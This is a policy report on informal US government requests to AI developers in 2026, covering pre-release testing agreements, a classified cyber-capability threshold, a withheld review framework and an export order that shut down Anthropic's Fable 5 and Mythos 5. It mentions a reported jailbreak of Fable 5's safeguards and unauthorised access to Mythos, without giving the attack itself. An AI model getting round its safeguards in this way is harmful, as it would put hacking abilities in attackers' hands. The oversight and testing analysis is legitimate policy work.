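# Informal Government Requests to AI Developers: How They Work and How They Could Be Made Transparent and Open to Challenge

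## What an informal government request is

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its new AI model GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Although no law required it to agree, OpenAI started with this small group at the US government's request, as it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

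A government makes an informal request when it asks a developer to do something, or not to do it, without a legal order. A formal order is a decision made under a legal power, and it binds the developer, who can normally challenge it in court.

A government request can be informal even when it appears in an official document. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order binds federal agencies but only invites developers to take part. It tells agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which companies can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other selected organisations get them. It states that it imposes no mandatory licence and creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer that takes part cannot sue under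 the order if officials mishandle its model.

Other terms describe some of the same requests. Hoover Institution testimony to the US Senate (2025) defines jawboning as trying to "persuade or pressure by the force of one's position of authority". American lawyers use the word mostly for pressure to suppress speech. In Japanese and Korean law, administrative guidance means official advice or requests that seek voluntary cooperation.

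### From public statement to binding order

Official pressure on a company can be mild or heavy. At the mild end, officials say publicly what they would like to happen. The invitation in the executive order is an example, since it addresses the whole industry and names no company.

Private advice and private requests are more direct, because officials speak to a particular firm about a particular decision. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold models from testers in the United Kingdom. The request became public because someone told a reporter. Its stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models.

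A request with an implied threat is worded as politely as any other, but the circumstances make refusal look dangerous without anyone mentioning a penalty. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, which has unusual hacking ability. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out, but it would have risked worsening an already poor relationship. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk that March.

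A binding order is the most forceful kind of government demand. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By one official's account, the government went from asking to ordering within a day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts the episode and repeats the anonymous senior official's statement to Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

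That speed matters for how developers interpret later requests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic now works as an implicit threat behind every request to a maker of advanced models, including the one OpenAI received two weeks later. The White House rejects this reading. One official told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) on the later wide release of GPT-5.6, that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts can be sincere, because an official may intend only to ask while the company interprets the request in light of what just happened to its competitor. US courts try to separate persuasion from coercion, which is harder when the threat comes from recent events rather than from anything an official said.

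Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, doubts that the line exists, because an official's words always carry the state's power. He sorts official pressure along two axes, private to public and informal to formal, which track how easily an outsider can see it. More visible pressure is not necessarily more or less forceful, and a public speech can carry much more force than a private email. In 2004 the chairman of the US telecoms regulator gave a public speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", which no rule required. His agency then investigated a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000.

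### What officials ask for, and why

In this report, a developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best existing ones, or more capable, so the category changes as better models arrive. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Because there are so few of these companies, American officials can reach most of the domestic ones with a few phone calls, which helps explain why they can manage without general rules.

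The executive order uses a narrower category, the covered frontier model. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models fall into it by testing their cyber abilities against a classified threshold, so a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies.

Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. A tester might test whether the model can find a flaw in a web browser and turn it into a working attack without human help. When OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-5.6, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in two browsers but did not complete an attack by itself.

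The government's main tester is a Commerce Department centre called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at this nominally independent centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, so the agencies that make requests of developers also deal informally with each other.

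Officials want early access mainly because of cyberattacks. The administration had stayed away from AI regulation until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which the company said could exploit security weaknesses at an unprecedented pace (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). If the government gets such a model a few weeks before release, it can look for the weaknesses the model would find and have them patched. A slower release also gives hospitals, banks and utilities time to use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it.

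The length of that head start was disputed from the beginning. One draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14. Trump put off signing because he feared the order "could've been a blocker". The final version allows up to 30 days.

Security is not always the only motive for an informal request. Transformer, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that the request about Mythos was made partly because officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at the same time. Officials were protecting both the public from a dangerous tool and their own access to it. A developer that receives no written reasons cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

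### The case for asking informally

In the best-known defence of informal pressure, *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argues that regulators do well to use warnings instead of rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. He argues that informality is much harder to justify in mature industries.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, quotes Wu's argument for warnings at length, then attacks it. Wu argues that a regulator that writes a rule early makes long-lasting law on poor information and invites years of litigation, while one that does nothing lets the industry set its habits without public input. In Wu's view, a warning avoids both problems, and the regulator can usually withdraw it if it proves mistaken.

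Frontier AI closely fits Wu's conditions. Nobody knew in January 2026 what Mythos would be able to do in April. OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13 days before general release, while the executive order gave agencies 60 days just to design a framework.

The lack of a statute strengthens the argument. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the executive order invokes no statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had none. An official worried about a model due out within days could therefore make an informal request to the developer or use a power that Congress created for another purpose. The Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic, and the effect was blunter than that of the request over GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was unavailable to all users for nineteen days, whereas some companies could use GPT-5.6 throughout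 its preview.

Testing also depends on secrets that neither side would put on the public record. The developer hands over an unreleased product, and the testers may use classified methods and find unrepaired flaws in software that millions of people run. A published order explaining in detail why a model is dangerous could help attackers. The executive order therefore provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may gain closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies.

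Finally, a request burdens industry less than a licence does. Licensing requires every developer to apply and wait for permission before it can lawfully release a model, whereas a request affects only the firms that officials approach, and release remains lawful. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that voluntary testing needs no new legislation. It argues that a formal choke point, even one built with good intentions, would become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

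The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the flexibility of the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made with the White House in autumn 2026. Its argument relies on the commitments being public, because a federal agency could then punish a company that broke them. A request made in a private telephone call lacks that benefit. The paper also criticizes the document for leaving unclear when, and on what justification, the government itself may intervene.

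### The case against

Critics mostly object to what an informal request can leave out, such as the legal authority for it. Transformer noted that the White House had no specific power to block Mythos when it asked Anthropic to hold the model back, and no concrete thresholds for deciding when to try. Álvarez Ugarte warns that officials can ask for things that lie outside their jurisdiction, or that the law forbids them to order, and nobody with a right to object finds out in time.

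A request need not come with reasons or published criteria either. In August 2026 the administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish the voluntary framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Other firms might then stay out of government review because they knew too little about it. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had a copy.

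Just Security points out that the executive order also sets no date by which a model must be available to the general public. The order's 30 days run before the model goes to "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use it ahead of the public.

An informal request may also leave no public record. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wide release of GPT-5.6, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Without a document stating what the government asked for and when it stopped asking, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

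A formal order does not solve all these problems by itself. The Commerce Department disclosed no specific threat when it acted against Anthropic, and it negotiated the terms for lifting the controls in private, which left no guidance for the next company. But the order did have a legal basis that a court could examine.

Brito's objections to Wu are not only procedural. He calls the choice between warning and doing nothing a false one, since agencies can also open inquiries, hold workshops and make emergency rules. Against Wu's argument from uncertainty, he replies that regulators who know too little to write a good rule also know too little to issue a good warning, and that a warning that changes behaviour spreads its mistakes just as a rule does. He adds that companies cannot plan around demands that follow no announced principle.

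The inquiry and the workshop are of little use when a model launches within days. Emergency rulemaking works better, but it requires a statute that gives the agency power over the subject, and as of June 2026 no statute did so for the release of AI models.

Wu says that the target of a warning may simply decline to comply. Brito asks why an agency would bother to warn if refusal had no consequences. If refusal does have consequences, the warning works like a rule but lacks a rule's safeguards. The one exception is a request that succeeds because it tells the developer something new, for instance that its safeguards fail against a certain attack. A sensible company would act on that information without any fear of punishment. But informal requests tend to leave no evidence of whether the developer acted on information or out of fear.

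None of Wu's reasons, though, prevents officials from keeping a record. An official can ask quickly and still write the request down. Confidentiality is a reason to delay or edit disclosure, but not to leave the request unrecorded. Álvarez Ugarte similarly argues that officials should keep records of their dealings with companies and disclose them regularly, which he expects to reduce abuse without making regulators less effective.

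### Who has a stake, and what each could use

The developer has the clearest claim to an explanation. It receives the request, bears the direct consequences, and needs to know who is asking, for what, and until when. But it can't be relied on to protect anyone else's interests. Just Security argues that large firms confident of their access to the White House may gain more from shaping how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation, because joint control over who gets new models protects their lead.

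Informal requests also affect users and rival companies, who take no part in the discussions. OpenAI wrote that the restricted preview kept its best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", and it told ordinary ChatGPT users on the preview's help page that they would have to wait. Mondaq's *License To Model* warns that companies abroad may lose access to tools their operations depend on. Early access is itself a competitive advantage, and the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. As a hypothetical example of the abuse this allows, the Center for American Progress describes one political party's national committee getting a powerful model before an election while the other party's does not.

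The public has an interest in these requests even when no particular person has lost anything. Citizens need to know what officials ask for, and whether developers agree, to judge whether officials are asking for too much or too little. The Congressional Research Service notes that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, so a refusal can matter to the public as much as a request.

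Three remedies address these interests. A written-request right lets the developer insist that officials put an oral request in writing, stating its purpose, its content and who is responsible for it. Notice means telling the public, the legislature or the people affected that a request was made, either immediately or after a delay. Contestability is the practical ability to object to a request and have someone other than its author rule on the objection.

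Written requests, notice and a right to appeal depend on one another. A letter in a developer's files does not help a hospital that cannot get the model unless someone gives notice of the letter. An appeal also requires a written request to challenge. If only the developer can appeal, that right will not help a rival when the developer is content with the arrangement.

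## Requests to share models and test results before release

The US government asks developers in two ways to let it test models before release. Some developers have signed testing agreements with a Commerce Department centre, and the White House has invited the leading developers to join the review framework it created under Executive Order 14409. Britain makes the same request through its own testing institute, and in September 2026 American officials asked two developers to let the US government test their models first.

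### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

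Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the agreements, a developer lets CAISI test a model before its public release, and CAISI may assess it again afterward. CAISI and the developer also do research together.

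Developers frequently hand over a version with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks an ordinary model to write an attack on a utility's software, the model will probably refuse, and the tester won't learn whether it could have written the attack. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, which matters because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It also makes the handover more sensitive, since officials get access to something more dangerous than the product the company plans to sell.

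Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's staff in the tests. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information.

Information then goes back to the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST describes the changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements", so nothing in the published terms stops a company from releasing a model despite a worrying result. Officials were not blocking releases in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), though the newspaper thought early reviews could affect how and when models reach the public.

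By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is good evidence that companies cooperate, but NIST gave no findings with it, so it doesn't show whether a test has ever changed a product or a launch date.

The press release also omits most of the practical terms, including how many days testers get, whether the developer sends a copy of the model or only lets testers reach it on company servers, and whether either side can withdraw. NIST adds only that the drafters kept the agreements flexible to allow quick responses to advances in AI. The Congressional Research Service found that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the testing and left out some frontier developers. The May agreements added three companies, but not Meta.

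Outsiders could learn something from CAISI's published reports until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) dates the instruction to within days of Trump signing the executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies, so officials would still learn what the tests found.

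### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In its May press release, NIST called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. A month later, Section 3 of the White House order put the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the new scheme. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but it had no lead role. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting.

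The scheme starts with the classified threshold for covered frontier models, which the Director of the National Security Agency sets after consulting several other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. CAISI's agreements, however, cover national-security risks more broadly.

A developer can ask whether its model qualifies while the model is still "under development", but the order doesn't specify which office answers. Presumably the National Security Agency does, since its Director sets the threshold, but the text here refers only to "the Federal Government". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a developer learns about the assessment of its own model.

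If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days. This period comes before the trusted partners get access, and so before release. Press accounts, such as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, often call it the 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as an exclusive preview for the government.

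The order defines "access" no more precisely than the CAISI press release does. It provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against insiders who might misuse or leak what they see. A developer may still have to reveal more than the model. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built the model, what data they trained it on, and what their own staff found when they tried to make it misbehave. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

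Finally, the developer and the government "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners that get early access. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements about them, so how much say the government has in practice depends on how officials run the scheme. Commenting on Gold Eagle, the government's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI cannot release their best models until officials approve the partner list, Washington controls distribution without any legislation. That argument depends on officials having to approve the list, and the order itself gives them no veto.

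Section 3 also does not describe a model passing or failing, or provide for what happens if testers find something alarming on day 29. On the text alone, a developer that has handed over a model and heard nothing would be free to go ahead with its plan.

#### The clauses that limit the order

Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't cite section 3 as authority to block a model. It doesn't limit powers that come from other sources, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that existing laws give each department. The export-control order against Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed, therefore did not breach 3(c). The clause does not guarantee developers that the government won't stop a release.

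Section 5(c) rules out lawsuits under the order, and most executive orders contain the same sentence. If an official leaked details of an unreleased model, the company would need another legal basis to sue, such as a nondisclosure agreement. An organisation that officials kept off the list of trusted partners would be in a worse position, because it would probably have no such agreement.

### The framework finished in August 2026

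The order required agencies to design the framework but let them decide its contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported a White House official's statement that agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If that is right, it mostly describes what officials and the largest developers were already doing.

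OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios reporting cited by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But neither those three companies nor Meta had seen details of the final version when officials called companies to a briefing on 4 August. At the briefing, officials said the framework would stay unpublished and promised a public event to promote it later that month, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

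Officials appear to have withheld at least some of the text even though no secrecy rule required it. One official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, tportal reports. The White House was most protective of the criteria for deciding which models count and the method for measuring their cyber abilities, which it would share only with developers and researchers who needed them. Despite a lawsuit over the records, the administration was still refusing to hand over key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

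Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a serious defence of keeping these reviews private. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so secrecy does not deprive the public of a finished safety standard. On this view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start in learning what a new model can do in attack and defence, which any government would want to keep to itself. That is a good reason to hide what testers find, but a weaker one to hide which models they test or how long a review can last.

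De Mooy points to US export-control rules as a precedent. For decades they have published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government's own assessment methods stayed classified. This let companies work out whether a rule applied without showing adversaries how officials did their testing.

#### Which models are covered

People familiar with the plans told Politico that the reviews would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor. That description is too vague for a company to tell whether its own model is covered. Earlier rules relied on the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train a model, which a developer could calculate in advance. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

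As De Mooy explains, a developer can measure a count like this before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a company can add new abilities after the main training run with little extra computing. A threshold based on hacking ability, like the one in the order, reflects the actual worry much more closely, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until the model has been trained and tested. Classifying the threshold makes this worse, because a developer that tests its own model still can't tell whether the model meets it.

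Companies have asked for enough clarity to know in time whether future models will qualify and what security duties would follow. The largest developers can at least call someone who knows, but smaller ones may not be able to. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by more than two dozen organisations, argues that briefing only the largest companies puts small and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

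#### Who decides

Formally, the National Security Agency sets the threshold, but the requests that have become public came from other offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A developer might therefore deal with CAISI about testing, the National Security Agency about the threshold and the White House about who gets the model. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which office makes the final decision when they disagree.

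Outsiders also cannot tell who takes part. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one happened. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview with Axios and called the process "productive". Because he was describing a review of his own company's product, his comment is better evidence of good relations than of careful testing.

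The length of a review is uncertain too. The order allows "up to 30 days", but De Mooy notes that nobody outside has seen when the period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. She proposes that the release go ahead when the period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. The government could then not prolong a review just by staying silent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The published order doesn't support that description, but nobody outside can check whether the framework does.

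### Whether developers may also share models with Britain

Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from giving models to other governments, and this has already caused a dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before public release, but it depends on the developers' consent. Its director, Henry de Zoete, credits its access to "trusted relationships" with companies, and most of the important ones are American.

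The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's September 2026 request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the institute, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had operated without public announcement. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

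Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as available only to a set of US organisations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received the model, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both cases are consistent with the White House wanting only to get access first, since OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review. But nobody has published the dates on which each government got Astra, so the cases do not prove this.

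News reports also differ on what the White House asked for. Politico reported that developers were asked to wait until the US government had tested a model before sharing it with the institute. One Bloomberg report said they had to wait until American authorities judged the model secure. The Telegraph described a request not to share models with the institute before release. A developer could satisfy the Politico version by waiting a few weeks, while the Telegraph version would end British pre-release testing of American models. Because the request had no public text, neither the institute nor Parliament could establish which version was correct.

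The request did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. He was right to be cautious, because an official can withdraw or renew an informal request as easily as make one. The reported reversal also concerned only Britain, so other governments that want to test American models still have no public answer on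 whether they can.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House took a more open approach on 29 September 2026, when it released the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Anyone can read what the companies agreed to do.

Each company commits to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length:

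- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that a model breaks into computer systems on its own.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
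- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The government gets access to the model under the CAISI agreements and the executive order. Under the four layers of the accord, by contrast, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, not to the government or the public. The signatories say the steps will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but unless a company published the result, that confidence would have to be based only on knowing that an audit took place.

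The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company that signs is therefore helping to draft rules that might later bind it and its competitors.

Only Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI both signed the accord and were among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but did not have testing agreements in May. Because companies choose whether to join each arrangement, two equally dangerous models can have different safeguards depending on who made them.

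The accord set no deadlines at first. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on several, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

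Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding" after the meeting, but the dates make it easier to hold the companies to their commitments. In January anyone can ask Meta or Google whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Outsiders can't check compliance with the August framework this way because its deadlines and duties, if it has any, are secret.

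## Requests to delay or limit a release

The testing agreements and the September accord leave the release date to the developer. But American officials tried three times in 2026 to influence who could use a model and when. They made informal requests in April and June and issued a formal order in between.

### Wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction of events for Fortune, reports that Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

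By late April Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos. On 29 April an administration official told Bloomberg that officials had told the company they disagreed (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The official insisted on anonymity because the conversations were private. No published account names the person who spoke to Anthropic or quotes what they said, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked the company to drop its plan or only said they disliked it.

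Officials worried about security and computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* points out that the concern about computing power was partly practical, because the National Security Agency was itself using Mythos. On security, officials could cite a breach on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, when a small group from a private online forum got into the model without permission. But Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to a few organisations at the time, so the breach is weak evidence that adding 70 more would have made security worse.

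The government did not announce an end to its objection. Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Herrera and Nolan date this to "several weeks" before 18 June, which probably means May. If so, officials accepted a longer list than the one they had opposed in April, and they did not publicly explain the change. By then, Anthropic was submitting names for approval, although no law required it to.

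Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Other press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which replied that there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request. None of these accounts mentions the customer having a chance to respond to the suspicion before losing access.

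The longer list damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. Officials were therefore already considering a formal order while still dealing with Anthropic through private conversations.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to everyone. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

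Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

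Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had reason to want the company to do well. Amazon declined to describe its discussions with the government. The evidence that prompted a formal order therefore reached officials partly through private calls that left no public record.

#### The disputed warning

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June before the order arrived. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

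David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, publicly gave the government's version the next day. He wrote that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had seen no details and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

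Anthropic accepts that it told officials the jailbreak was minor, and officials may have taken that as a refusal, which would explain part of the disagreement. The accounts of the timing are harder to reconcile, because hours of talks early on Friday don't fit with a first call at 1 p.m. No published email or call note shows which account is correct.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with 12 numbered questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published it as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The members asked when and through what channel officials had first raised concerns, whether officials had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Most of these questions would have been easy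 to answer if officials had made their first request in writing, even in a short email.

#### How one letter shut down two models

Lutnick's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Companies can usually tell from published rules whether they need a licence to export something. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can also inform a single company "individually by specific notice" that it needs one. The regulation Lutnick used allows this when BIS finds an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

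This kind of letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a rule, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It is also confidential. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" (News Times, 2026, quoting a Bloomberg story). Anthropic had to do this before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

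The letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar from using them.

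#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in a story carried by the Miami Herald that Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named the category of risk that the regulation requires but offered no facts to show that the risk existed.

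Anthropic had to work out the facts for itself. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the jailbreak as Anthropic's "understanding" of the government's concern and said the company had received only verbal evidence.

Officials anonymously gave reporters other explanations. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further concern that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Semafor could not establish which organisation or how the White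 House had found out. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak by improving its safeguards, but that would do little about a Chinese organisation already using Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. The company could not know what would end the ban without knowing which concern mattered most.

The government had a serious security argument. Anthropic had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the model's hacking abilities from the public, so any report of a way around them deserved urgent attention. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable.

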